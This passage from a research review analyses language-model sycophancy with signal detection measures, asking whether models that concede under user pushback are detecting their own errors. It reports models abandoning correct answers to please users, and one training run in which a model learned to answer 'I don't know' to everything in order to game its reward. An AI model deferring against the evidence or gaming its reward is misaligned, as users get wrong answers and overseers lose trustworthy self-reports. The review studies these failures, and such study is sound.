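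A model could instead estimate an adviser's reliability from experience. In *BaRe-Mem* (2026), Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 gave lower accuracy estimates for more misleading advisers, but still estimated about 20 percent accuracy for advisers who were almost never right.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, measured sycophancy without needing to know the adviser's accuracy. They asked models for the probability of an outcome before and after seeing a piece of evidence, and for how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. Bayes' rule then shows whether these probabilities are consistent. They also added an opinion to the prompt, attributed either to the user or to an unnamed third party. If a model moved further toward the opinion when it was the user's, they counted the difference as sycophancy, since neither person had shown any special knowledge. The method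 works on questions with no agreed answer, such as moral ones, but it tests only consistency, so a model can do well on it and still be badly wrong.

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) tests models on factual claims about which a user is unlikely to know anything the model does not, and screens out messages that contain new evidence. The score is the slope of the model's expressed log odds on the user's, times 100, so 20 means that the model moves a fifth as far as the user. The ideal score on these claims is close to zero. It may not be exactly zero, because even an unsupported belief is slight evidence if people are right more often than not. Among leading models, scores in conversation ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. When users assigned a task that took the claim for granted, scores ranged from 17 to 70.

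## What a concession is evidence of

A model might concede an answer because its confidence in the answer was already low, because the user's alternative looked better once mentioned, or because it tends to concede on questions that look hard. Only in the first case would the concession be a report on the model's own accuracy. But all three can produce a positive d', which requires only that the model concede its wrong answers more often than its right ones.

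### Doubt and the appeal of another answer

When a question has two options, any probability a model doesn't give to one answer must go to the other. If it gives its answer 0.6, the alternative gets 0.4. In an open question, the remaining probability can be spread over many alternatives. Suppose a model is asked for Henry I's county of birth and gives Kent a probability of 0.40, Yorkshire 0.35 and Norfolk 0.05, with the rest spread over other counties. By these estimates, Kent is more likely wrong than right whichever county the user proposes, but the model has far more reason to accept Yorkshire than Norfolk.

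This affects experiments like the one by Basta and colleagues, in which the user proposes the correct answer when the model is wrong and an incorrect one when it is right. A model could ignore its first answer and judge each proposal on its merits, accepting 70 percent of the correct proposals and 30 percent of the incorrect ones. Its d' would be 1.05, even though it never assessed its own answer.

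Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined doubt and appeal separately in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*. They put each multiple-choice question to a model 50 or 100 times and measured doubt by the spread of its answers. The model then answered a version with four options, and the user suggested a fifth that was always wrong. On economics questions, seven models switched to the suggestion 10.1 percent of the time on average when all the samples had agreed, and 37.6 percent when they had not. On medical diagnosis, the rates were 29.0 and 39.6 percent, so doubt of this kind explains few of the concessions there.

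The models also conceded more often when the user suggested a more appealing wrong option, the one the models had chosen most often during sampling. This included questions where their samples all agreed. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of appeal, because the researchers also made the four starting options more plausible, which could have increased doubt about the original answer.

### What a neutral challenge isolates

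A neutral challenge such as "Are you sure?" doesn't suggest another answer, so the appeal of the user's alternative cannot explain a concession. Concessions can still be somewhat selective without a suggested answer, as in Basta and colleagues' neutral control. But the model has to come up with the replacement itself. If it has low confidence in Kent but can't produce a better answer, it may keep Kent, and the researcher will not record its low confidence.

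Most benchmarks cannot show how much it matters that the user proposes an answer because, as *Are You Sure You're Sure?* points out, the user in each benchmark either always or never names one. Huang and Zhang varied this, using short moral accounts that the model judged "wrong" or "acceptable". Ten models ranked in similar orders across three statements of the opposite verdict that differed in the user's confidence, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. The rankings were also similar across three objections that named no verdict, at 0.88. Between the two groups, the average correlation was −0.01. GPT-5 mini's rate of changed verdicts rose by 38.1 points when the user was fairly confident of the opposite verdict, but by only 4.7 after "I don't think your answer is right." For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points.

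With only two verdicts available, both kinds of objection implied the same alternative. If each model's doubt alone determined when it conceded, the models should have ranked similarly under both kinds. The wording itself must therefore have had an effect, although its size depends on how the model gives its final answer. When the models had to answer yes or no, the correlation between the two groups rose to between 0.34 and 0.65, depending on how the analysis handled the models' growing tendency to say no under pressure.

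### Comparing answers to the same question

Differences in difficulty between questions can produce a positive d' in a model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones among equally hard questions. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, of which the model gets 45 right, and 50 hard ones, of which it gets 20 right. When challenged, it concedes 20 percent of its answers to easy questions and 60 percent of its answers to hard ones, regardless of whether they are correct. It concedes 19 of its 35 wrong answers (H = 54 percent) and 21 of its 65 right ones (F = 32 percent). This gives a d' of 0.57, entirely because hard questions account for a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

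A researcher can remove this effect by sampling several answers to each question, keeping the questions that produce both right and wrong answers, and challenging each stored answer in a separate conversation. Each comparison is then between two answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty cannot distinguish them. Within each set of questions, the model in the example would have a d' of 0.

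*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) applies the same principle to stated confidence. It calculates AUROC2 only between right and wrong attempts of equal difficulty, then averages the results, giving more weight to groups with more such pairs. Across nine benchmarks and four models, the average was 0.74, so stated confidence contained information beyond difficulty. No user challenged these attempts, so the result is not evidence that concessions would also contain such information.

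Comparing answers to one question introduces another problem. If a model usually gets a question right, its wrong answers are also its unusual ones. A model that answers again tends to return to its usual answer, so it can appear to have detected an error when it hasn't. Huang and Zhang showed how strong this tendency can be by replaying moral verdicts that a model had given in only a minority of samples. An opposing opinion increased the return to the usual verdict by 33 to 77 points in nine of ten models, and other wordings had much the same effect.

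In their arithmetic task, they corrected for this by separating the questions Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually got right from those it usually got wrong. For each group, they measured how much more the challenge increased changes to wrong answers than to right ones. The difference was 60.7 points in the first group and 41.4 in the second. A preference for the usual answer inflates the first figure and reduces the second, so averaging the two cancels it out. This assumes that the preference is equally strong in both groups, which contained only 14 and 7 questions.

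Even a concession that passes these tests may not reflect doubt that existed before the challenge. Sonnet wrote out calculations in 15 percent of its replies when no one objected, but in 70 to 91 percent after most of the objections. Between 85 and 94 percent of the replies with calculations ended with the correct answer. When the user was fairly confident of the opposite answer, almost all of the increase in Sonnet's changed answers came from replies with visible calculations, while most of Haiku's increase came from replies without them. Sonnet's concessions are therefore good evidence that its first answer was wrong, but weak evidence of doubt before the user objected.

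Rechecking also depends on what the conversation already contains. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet's answers with worked solutions in which one error carried through to a wrong result. Sonnet corrected 57 percent of these after "I don't think your answer is right" and 38 percent after "Are you sure?" After adjusting for changes that happened without an objection, including the faulty working reduced corrections by 29 and 41 percentage points, respectively, compared with giving the same wrong result alone.

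### Following the user's words or abandoning a verdict

Writing the model's first answer for it also lets researchers compare models that would otherwise begin with different answers. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this for 741 versions of open models saved at different stages of training. In one of their moral scenarios, a person bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote a one-line verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, and they ran every scenario with both "wrong" and "acceptable" as that verdict. The user then stated an opinion, objected without naming a verdict, or made an irrelevant remark, and the model gave a second verdict.

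These conversations provide two measures, each averaged over the two planted verdicts:

deference = ½ × [P("wrong" | user says "wrong") − P("wrong" | user says "acceptable")]

capitulation = P(verdict abandoned | user opposes it) − P(verdict abandoned | irrelevant remark)

Suppose a model abandons the planted verdict 10 percent of the time after the irrelevant remark and 50 percent of the time after a user's opinion, whether it opposes or supports the verdict. Its capitulation is 0.40, but its deference is 0 because the user's side makes no difference. Another model might abandon the verdict 40 percent of the time after the remark or an opposing opinion, but only 10 percent of the time after a supporting one. Its capitulation is 0 and its deference is 0.15.

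Real models usually show both. OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had a deference of 0.42 and a capitulation of 0.54 at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Earlier in pretraining, it abandoned 46 percent of the planted verdicts after the irrelevant remark alone. Without that comparison, a researcher would have counted all those changes as yielding.

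The study provides neither H nor F because the researchers planted both verdicts regardless of which was correct. It does make it less likely that features of the question explain most yielding. An ambiguous account should be ambiguous for closely related models, but models trained from the same base yielded on different accounts. Huang and Cai first used a sibling model's responses without pressure to predict how strongly a model would yield to an opposing opinion on each account. Adding the sibling's own pattern of yielding removed at most 44 percent of the remaining error.

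A planted verdict is an imperfect substitute for the model's own. Huang and Zhang compared planted minority verdicts with ones the models had produced themselves. When faced with an opposing opinion, the models abandoned both at rates within about four points of each other. Without pressure, they abandoned the planted verdicts about nine points more often, so the increase due to pressure looked smaller for planted verdicts.

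### Yielding without knowing the answer

Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, kept the models' own answers and recorded whether each was right and whether it changed under pressure. They tested three models in six languages on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and on a multilingual version of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. None of their four kinds of pressure named another answer. They call giving up a right answer "true sycophancy" and giving up a wrong one "uninformed deference", and treat both as failures. Their published shares yield H, F, d' and c:

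| Model | Questions | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 79% | 49% | 0.83 | −0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 85% | 64% | 0.67 | −0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 74% | 36% | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 68% | 44% | 0.63 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | TruthfulQA | 64% | 21% | 1.15 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | MMLU | 69% | 23% | 1.21 | 0.12 |

Every model gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, but the study's classification obscures this by counting both as failures. The study had no control conversation without pressure, so these figures include answers that would have changed anyway, and a model's wrong answers may be less stable than its right ones. The wrong answers also probably came from harder questions. A d' of about 1 therefore describes what the models did but does not establish that they sensed their errors. A hit here is also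 not necessarily a correction, because the model may have replaced one wrong answer with another.

The comparison between languages is more revealing because the questions were the same in both. On TruthfulQA, Qwen answered 70 percent correctly in English and 60 percent in Japanese. It then abandoned 64 percent of its right answers in English but only 10 percent in Japanese. If its concessions mainly reflected doubt, we would expect it to concede less often in English, where it was right more often.

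*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) varied how hard it was for a model to check the user's claim, using logic puzzles in which a list of clues determines, for example, who owns which pet. A solver program found the smallest number of clues needed to refute each wrong answer the user would propose. In each of twelve pairs of questions, both questions used the same puzzle and clues, but refuting the user's answer took one clue in one question and between 4 and 16 in the other. With reasoning switched off, eight models adopted the user's answer in 6.4 percent of conversations when one clue was enough to refute it, and in 48.0 percent when 12 or 16 were needed.

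The researchers then separated puzzles that a model could solve from those it could not. Each conversation belonged to one of 13 pressure conditions, and the researchers called a puzzle solvable if the model's first answer was right in at least 80 percent of the other twelve, and unsolvable if it was right in at most 20 percent. On the harder puzzles, models conceded in 11 of 310 conversations about solvable ones (3.5 percent) and in 114 of 321 about unsolvable ones (35.5 percent). Models therefore followed the user on a puzzle they could not solve much more often than they gave up an answer they could find themselves.

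Treating those two rates as F and H gives a d' of about 1.4. Every proposed answer was wrong, so the appeal of a correct proposal cannot explain the gap between the rates, but question difficulty can. The rates compare questions that a model nearly always solves with questions it almost never solves, whereas a test of doubt would compare right and wrong answers to the same question. A model might concede on puzzles it rarely solves because it detects that its answer is weak, or because it tries and fails to refute the user's claim.

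More reasoning removed the concessions. With reasoning at the maximum setting, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 100 and 98 percent of the harder puzzles and adopted none of the user's wrong answers. With reasoning off, they had adopted them at rates of 19.2 and 12.5 percent. Sonnet's drop is overstated, because many of its replies on the largest puzzles exceeded the length limit and could not be scored. In the conversations available at both settings, its rate fell by only 7.8 percentage points.

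### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Psychologists have studied a similar choice that people make when no one challenges their answers. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) had people answer questions from memory and then decide whether to volunteer or withhold each answer, and measured how well these decisions tracked accuracy. Higham (2007) analysed this choice with type-2 signal detection theory.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) adapted the procedure for 20 language models and 524 questions in six areas, including learning, attention and social reasoning. In five of the areas, each model answered, chose to keep or withdraw its answer, and then chose whether to bet that it was correct. The model could withdraw an answer without replacing it, so its choice could reveal doubt even when it had no better answer. Nobody objected to the answer, so neither social pressure nor another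 person's proposal could influence the choice.

Cacioli's main score is the share of wrong answers withdrawn minus the share of right ones withdrawn, or H − F. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 39 points, and Haiku 4.5 came second with 32. Five models, four of them from Google's Gemini family, kept at least 95 percent of their answers, whether right or wrong. A low score does not prove that a model lacks information about its errors. A model that withdrew 4 percent of its wrong answers and 0.1 percent of its right ones would have a d' of 1.3, which means it would distinguish its errors fairly well. It would still score only 3.9 points because it would rarely withdraw an answer.

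In *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), Cacioli screened the same data with checks modelled on those that clinical personality tests use to detect distorted answers. The screen flagged models that kept at least 95 percent of their wrong answers, withdrew at least half of their right ones, or withdrew right answers more often than wrong ones. It also flagged models that withdrew at least half of the answers that most other models kept. Four of the 20 models failed. For the other 16, keeping an answer had an average correlation of 0.18 with its being right, compared with −0.20 for the four that failed.

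The screen is better at finding extreme response habits than at finding a lack of sensitivity. The model with a d' of 1.3 would fail because it kept too many wrong answers. A simulated model that kept 80 percent of its answers at random passed, although its choices were unrelated to whether the answers were correct. Cacioli acknowledges that the screen misses such mild biases, and uses the correlation with correctness to find them.

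Cacioli also responds to the objection that keeping or withdrawing an answer is a trained habit and involves no introspection. Cacioli accepts that the choices may be trained and claims only that some models' choices carry information about which answers are right. The data support that claim but do not show where the information comes from. It could come from the difficulty of the questions, since the battery compares right and wrong answers to different questions.

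### Ackerman's two games

Ackerman tried to remove the effect of question difficulty statistically. In the Delegate Game, where a model answers a question or passes it to a teammate, he controlled for the question's subject, its length, its share of non-alphabetic characters and, where available, human ratings of its difficulty. For some models, he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Weak correlations between being right and choosing to answer remained after these controls.

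Surface features often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own accuracy did, and nearly 30 percent of the features that predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated factual questions with numerical answers more often, even though they did better than average on them. Statistical controls remove only the effects of features researchers thought to measure, so the remaining correlation may still partly reflect question difficulty. Comparing answers to the same question would remove the effect of difficulty entirely, but this is hard to do in a delegation game because the model decides whether to delegate before it answers.

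The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. It shows the model a question from an earlier test, tells it that its previous answer was wrong, and asks for a different one, without showing the previous answer. The model succeeds if it changes its answer, which requires working out what it would have said. The control prompt instead claims that the earlier response was lost in transmission and asks the model to choose again. A model that changes 20 percent of its answers in the control and 60 percent in the game achieves half of the possible improvement over the control, about the best result any model reached.

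Guessing at random or adding noise to the choice would also change answers. Ackerman tested for these strategies using the probabilities available for some models. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini produced results on both sets of questions that neither these strategies nor picking an implausible option could explain. The game resembles a challenge because the model is told it was wrong, which may happen even when its earlier answer was right. But obeying the instruction is not a sign of doubt. The game therefore provides evidence about whether a model can predict its own behavior, which is a different ability from detecting its mistakes.

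### One signal or several

If one internal signal governed stated confidence, choices and concessions, researchers could measure whichever was easiest and draw conclusions about the others. The most direct evidence for a shared signal comes from Kumaran, who found a direction in the models' internal activity associated with stating confidence. Changing the activity along that direction altered the models' later decisions about whether to show or withhold an answer.

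*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that in four models, stated confidence and confidence based on token probabilities each predicted whether the model would decline to answer, even after accounting for the other. The two measures could reflect separate signals, or they could be noisy readings of the same one. Two noisy readings would also each improve the prediction, just as two imperfect thermometers together give a better estimate than either alone.

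A single signal could explain DeepSeek-R1's behavior in Cacioli's battery, although the behavior looks like stronger evidence for separate signals. In four areas, R1 answered every question correctly yet withdrew between 91 and 99 percent of its answers. On 32.6 percent of all items, it withdrew an answer and also bet that it was correct, which no other model did on more than 0.6 percent. One signal could produce this pattern if R1 required very high confidence to keep an answer but little to bet on it. R1 would then withdraw and bet on every answer with confidence between the two thresholds. Apart from noise, one signal with fixed thresholds could not also produce answers that the model kept but refused to bet on, and R1 produced none.

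The published counts are too incomplete to settle the matter. The R1 counts cover only 248 of the 524 items and include no refusals to bet. The Haiku 4.5 counts include no withdrawals, although the same paper reports that Haiku withdrew about half of its wrong answers.

Cacioli also finds little relation between how selectively models withdraw answers and whether they choose to ask for a hint or decline before answering. The correlation across models was 0.17, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.57. This is weak evidence for separate signals, because it compares a measure of sensitivity with how often a model answered without help, which is largely a measure of bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew answers very selectively but answered directly on 98.6 percent of the questions where it could have asked for a hint. It might have had the same information in both cases but different thresholds for acting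 on it.

None of these studies includes a user who objects, so they don't show whether concessions draw on the same signal as confidence. Basta and colleagues found that models which readily gave up answers could still refuse unauthorised actions, which is a reason not to assume that concessions and confidence share a signal. A direct test would collect stated confidence, a keep-or-withdraw choice and a response to a neutral challenge for the same stored answers, each in a separate conversation. If all three reflected one signal, the same answers should look doubtful on each measure, allowing for noise and different thresholds.

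### Claims about self-knowledge and claims about behavior

To show that concessions reveal knowledge of its own errors, a study must at least challenge answers that the model produced itself, prevent the appeal of a proposed answer from explaining the result, and hold difficulty constant. The studies meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Study | Model's own answer | Appeal of a correct proposal ruled out | Difficulty held constant |
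|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Cai, planted verdicts | No | Does not apply | Yes |
| Pokharel and Agrawal, six languages | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yang and colleagues, logic puzzles | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cacioli, keep or withdraw | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ackerman, Delegate Game | Not yet given | Yes | In part |
| Huang and Zhang, arithmetic | Yes | When the user names no answer | Yes |

Only Huang and Zhang's arithmetic task meets all three, and only when the objection doesn't propose an answer. After "I don't think your answer is right," Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 65 points more often than right ones, after the correction for its usual answer. This supports the claim that Sonnet can find its own errors when a user prompts it to look. Because Sonnet often recalculated, the result doesn't show that it already knew which answers were wrong. A researcher could test that by forbidding written working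 and requiring Sonnet to choose immediately whether to keep or withdraw its answer.

The other designs support narrower claims. Huang and Cai measure how a model responds to a user's words, and Yang and colleagues show that models mostly concede on problems they lack the ability to solve. The Delegate Game comes closer to measuring self-knowledge, because its correlations remain after at least some controls for difficulty.

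A study that met every condition would still need to rule out ordinary skill at checking answers. Another model given the same question and answer might identify the error just as well. If so, the first model's concession would not depend on special access to its own state. To test this, the researcher could have a second model of similar ability judge the same stored answers. The case for self-knowledge would be stronger if the first model's choices predicted its errors better than the second model's judgments did.

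## Whether pressure and training move only the criterion

Reporting d' and c separately is useful only if the two can change separately. Researchers can calculate both from any pair of hit and false-alarm rates, so a change in c doesn't prove that a threshold moved. Stronger evidence would be a treatment that changes c without changing d', which psychologists call selective influence. Basta and colleagues' results are mixed. Their instruction to revise only on evidence mostly changed c, but citations also lowered d' in four models.

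### How to test for selective influence

The usual test keeps the questions the same and changes only the reasons for preferring one response. A researcher could tell a model in one run that a tenth of its challenged answers are wrong and in another that half are, or could vary the stated penalty for giving up a right answer. Neither change gives the model information about any particular answer, so neither should help it recognise its errors. Maniscalco recommends these manipulations for measuring a type-1 ROC.

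If the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, theory also gives the best criterion:

c = (1 / d') × ln[((1 − w) / w) × (cost of giving up a right answer / cost of keeping a wrong one)]

Here w is the share of answers that are wrong. If both kinds of error are equally bad and d' is 1, the best c is 0 when half the answers are wrong and 2.2 when a tenth are. If d' is 2, the best c when a tenth are wrong falls to 1.1, because the base rate matters less when the evidence is stronger.

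Each run gives one pair of H and F. If only the threshold moved, all the pairs lie on one ROC, but d' may still differ between them. Suppose the curve for wrong answers is 1.25 times as wide as the curve for right ones. A model with a high threshold might concede 42 percent of its wrong answers and 7 percent of its right ones, for a d' of 1.3. With a low threshold on the same two curves, it would concede 92 and 69 percent, for a d' of 0.9. A researcher who compared only the d' values would wrongly report a loss of sensitivity. In z units, these pairs lie on a straight line with a slope of 0.8. Any two points lie on a line, so testing whether the pairs do takes at least three runs. Type-2 d' can also change with the threshold, even for an ideal observer.

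A nonsignificant change in d' is weak evidence that sensitivity did not change, since a small study could easily miss a real difference. A better method is to decide beforehand how large a change would matter, then check whether the confidence interval for the change lies inside that margin.

### Stated risk

Servajean and Servajean also varied the stakes for their three models on the same two-option tasks. The prompt attached a high risk to one answer, to the other, or to neither. No user objected, so c here measures a lean toward one answer over the other. GPT-5 adjusted the most, with c below −0.6 on every task when one answer carried the high risk and above 0.6 when the other did. Most of the shifts in the other two models also went in the expected direction, though some were small or not significant.

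Sensitivity mostly stayed the same across prompts. Of 27 comparisons of d', 19 showed no significant difference and four were inconclusive against a margin of 0.1. In the other four, d' differed by 13, 18, 37 and 41 percent. The three largest differences were all in GPT-5, and the two largest involved the same warning on the missing-"the" task.

Servajean and Servajean compared the prompts in pairs and did not check whether the three points for each task lay on one ROC. If the prompts produced different curves, that could explain part of the change, particularly in GPT-5, whose threshold moved furthest. GPT-5 also reasons before it answers, so the warning may have changed how it reasoned about the sentence. A researcher who varies stakes in a challenge study should expect mainly a shift in c, but cannot assume it.

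### Stated base rates and post-training

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six open models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and some prompts stated how common AI texts were. An ideal observer would shift the log odds of every answer by the change in the prior log odds. If the stated share of AI texts rose from 50 to 80 percent, the shift would be ln 4, or 1.39. The base models shifted by less than an ideal observer would, and most post-trained models by more. A post-trained model may therefore move c in the right direction but too far when it is told a base rate.

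Post-training also changed sensitivity, lowering d' by 0.34 on average. The models had the necessary information, since simple classifiers trained on their internal activity separated human-written from AI-written text well. The models' own answers did not, and often ranked the human-written texts as more likely to be AI-written. Laubrock points out that bias cannot produce this reversal. A lean toward answering "human" affects all texts alike, so it cannot change how they rank.

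Post-training improved the answers on another task, judging whether negated statements were true. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news texts to the training data, the answers improved on newspaper and textbook texts but became inverted on chat messages. So if an assistant concedes more than its base model, a researcher cannot attribute the difference to the criterion without measuring both rates.

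A pilot study for the same work shows how a strong bias can hide good discrimination. Four commercial models judged AI-written chat messages under five prompts, and none labelled more than 16 percent of them as AI. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings separated AI from human messages with an area under the curve between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt.

### Temperature and the rescored answers

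Temperature sets how randomly a model samples its words. In March 2026, Cacioli tested whether raising it moves only the criterion. In three open models, the criterion shifted, but confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, even though accuracy fell. This test isn't comparable to human experiments that vary the payoffs and keep the stimulus the same, because raising the temperature changes the model's answers. The new errors may be easier or harder to detect. A challenge study can avoid this problem by storing the answers first and varying only what follows them.

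The March analysis used an automatic scorer that later proved faulty. Cacioli reused its data in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, and the July 30, 2026 version of that paper reports that the scorer missed 53 percent of one model's correct answers and 26 percent of another's. The scorer tended to reject correct answers inside longer sentences, which penalised wordy models. Cacioli added a rule that accepts such answers, which raised agreement with human judges from 0.76 to 0.86, and recomputed the results. No rescored version of the March analysis appears to have come out.

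The corrected labels cast doubt on part of the March analysis's finding. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, normalised information varied by only 0.009 for Mistral and 0.016 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, although their accuracy fell. For Llama-3-8B-Base, it varied by 0.103, and confidence became more informative as accuracy fell. The rise in sensitivity is therefore well supported for only one of the three original models. These results don't directly refute the March analysis, which used different measures and temperatures up to 2.0. The corrected labels are also imperfect, since 18.4 percent of the answers that the corrected scorer still rejects are right.

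In the July 15 version, the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence was, without exception. Rescoring also changes this result. The correlation weakens from −1 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and disappears on Natural Questions, and Mistral's confidence drops from most informative to third. The z-ROC slopes are still unequal, ranging from 0.78 to 1.18 on the corrected TriviaQA labels, so for some of these models d' would change with the threshold even if nothing else did.

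### Shifting the criterion inside a model

The best evidence that sensitivity and the criterion can move separately comes from *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, which asks models whether an action is worth taking. One question asks whether using a humidifier is wise in a very dry room. A fixed rule scores how much closer the action brings the room to normal, from −3 to 3, and the right answer is yes when the score is above zero. Plotting how often a model says yes against this score gives a rising curve. Its slope measures sensitivity, and the score at which it crosses 50 percent measures the criterion. A positive crossing point means the model is too reluctant to act.

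The researchers made a steered copy of each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity as it ran. They then trained each original model to reproduce its copy's answers, which put the change into the original's weights. In a separate experiment, they trained the same models on the correct answers.

| Model | Slope before | After copying | After correct answers | Crossing before | After copying | After correct answers |
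|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | 2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | 1.88 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | 2.17 | 0.30 | −0.41 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | 3.47 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Copying made all four models readier to act, and no slope changed significantly, partly because the researchers chose a steering strength that kept sensitivity close to its starting value. The result therefore shows that a nearly pure criterion shift is possible, but not that steering usually produces one. An equivalence test limited the change in slope to 0.12 in either direction for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, but was inconclusive for the other two models.

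Results on other benchmarks are more persuasive. c moved toward acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark scored. On the five benchmarks that allowed a threshold-free measure, the area under the ROC curve changed by at most 0.02 for every model. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of case, rose by up to six points where a model had been too reluctant to act. It mostly fell or barely changed where the model had already been too ready to act, as expected if only the threshold had shifted.

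Training on correct answers raised the slope in every model and brought the crossing point close to zero. A steeper slope by itself moves the crossing point toward zero, but it would have left the crossing points between about 0.5 and 1.8, so the training also changed the models' underlying lean. The gain in sensitivity did not carry over to the other benchmarks.

An apparent criterion may partly be a preference for a particular word. When the researchers reworded their questions so that "no" meant acting, most of the shift from copying reversed direction, so the models had mostly become readier to say "yes". Some of the shift was more general, because on two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers, the two models tested moved further than versions trained only to favor "yes". Concessions could have the same problem if a model simply tends to begin with "You're right". A researcher could check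 by asking the model half the time whether it stands by its answer and half the time whether it withdraws it.

### When training teaches only caution

Psychologists have mistaken a criterion shift for a gain in skill. Games such as *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* are meant to help people recognise fake news by showing them how manipulation works. In *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (2023), Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five earlier studies of these games using ROC curves. Where the true and fake items were comparable, players became more inclined to call any item false but no better at telling the two apart. On a test with only fake items, this shift would have looked like an improvement. Tests of sycophancy that include only mistaken users have the same weakness.

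### Training a model to report what it knows

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates, so its gains can be checked for a criterion shift. The researchers asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. To train the model, they made many randomly altered copies, scored each one, and moved the weights toward the higher-scoring copies. A copy earned one point for a correct answer and another if its claim to know or not know matched whether its answer was correct. When the researchers rewarded only the match, the model learned to reply "I don't know" to every trivia question, until they lowered the learning rate.

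Park and colleagues published type-2 d', and H, F and c can be calculated from it and their other figures. In the table, H is the share of wrongly answered questions for which the model said it did not know the answer, and F is the same share for correctly answered questions. A negative c means the model readily says it does not know.

| Model | H before → after | F before → after | d' before → after | c before → after |
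|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50% → 77% | 42% → 42% | 0.20 → 0.93 | 0.11 → −0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 85% → 69% | 77% → 29% | 0.29 → 1.02 | −0.87 → 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% → 53% | 52% → 19% | 0.64 → 0.94 | −0.37 → 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 81% → 66% | 80% → 31% | 0.04 → 0.92 | −0.87 → 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88% → 61% | 83% → 27% | 0.20 → 0.89 | −1.07 → 0.17 |

The criterion moved in every model, by more than one unit in Llama. If the curves have equal width, a threshold shift cannot explain the gains in d', because it would leave d' unchanged. If they have another shape, it could explain part of the gain, and the smallest Qwen model's results give reason to suspect this. Before training, the probabilities that model assigned to "yes" and "no" gave an AUROC2 of 0.67. Two normal curves of equal width with that area would have a d' of about 0.63, but the model's reports had a d' of only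 0.20. If the reports followed those probabilities, d' must have been above 0.63 at some other thresholds on the same curve. Moving the threshold could then have produced more than half of the improvement.

It could not have produced all of it, because AUROC2 rose to 0.75 while the model's accuracy stayed at about 42 percent. In the 3B and 7B models, the original areas of 0.60 and 0.68 match the original d' values well, so the threshold explains little there. But those models' accuracy rose by 15 and 10 points, and type-2 d' tends to rise with accuracy.

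Better use of question difficulty could also raise d' and AUROC2. Park and colleagues tested this by teaching the 1.5B model the answers to half of a set of questions about invented events and then training its self-reports on ordinary trivia. Its d' on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65. The model could not have used familiarity with the topics to tell which of these answers it had learned, so the result suggests it has some access to its own knowledge.

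R-Tuning, another method they tried, trains a model to answer what it knows and otherwise decline. It raised average precision, the method's own score, from 15 to 93 percent, while d' fell from 0.44 to −0.24. An ordinary score can therefore rise while sensitivity falls. Neither method involved a user who objected, so the effect on concessions is unknown.

### A reward that separates pressure from evidence

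Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, trained models to resist social pressure. They paired each question with two texts giving opposite evidence, and with a user who always asserted the same opinion but claimed one of three levels of authority. One part of the reward favored answers close to the one the model gave without pressure. Other parts favored answers that followed whichever text the model had received, and penalized vague agreement.

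After training, models kept their position under pressure slightly more often. The rate rose from 96.1 to 97.2 percent on factual questions and from 94.2 to 96.6 percent on matters of opinion. All seven models also responded more differently to the two texts than before. If the training had only taught them to defend one opinion whatever the evidence, those responses would have become more alike.

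A criterion shift could still explain the results. A model that discounted everything users said would follow the supplied text more closely, and its responses to opposite texts would differ more. The user never offered a valid correction for the model to accept, so the study has no hit rate. In a further test, where a user suggested a wrong answer, training reduced sycophantic answers by about 16 points in all five models. That test did not measure whether the models had also become less willing to accept correct suggestions.

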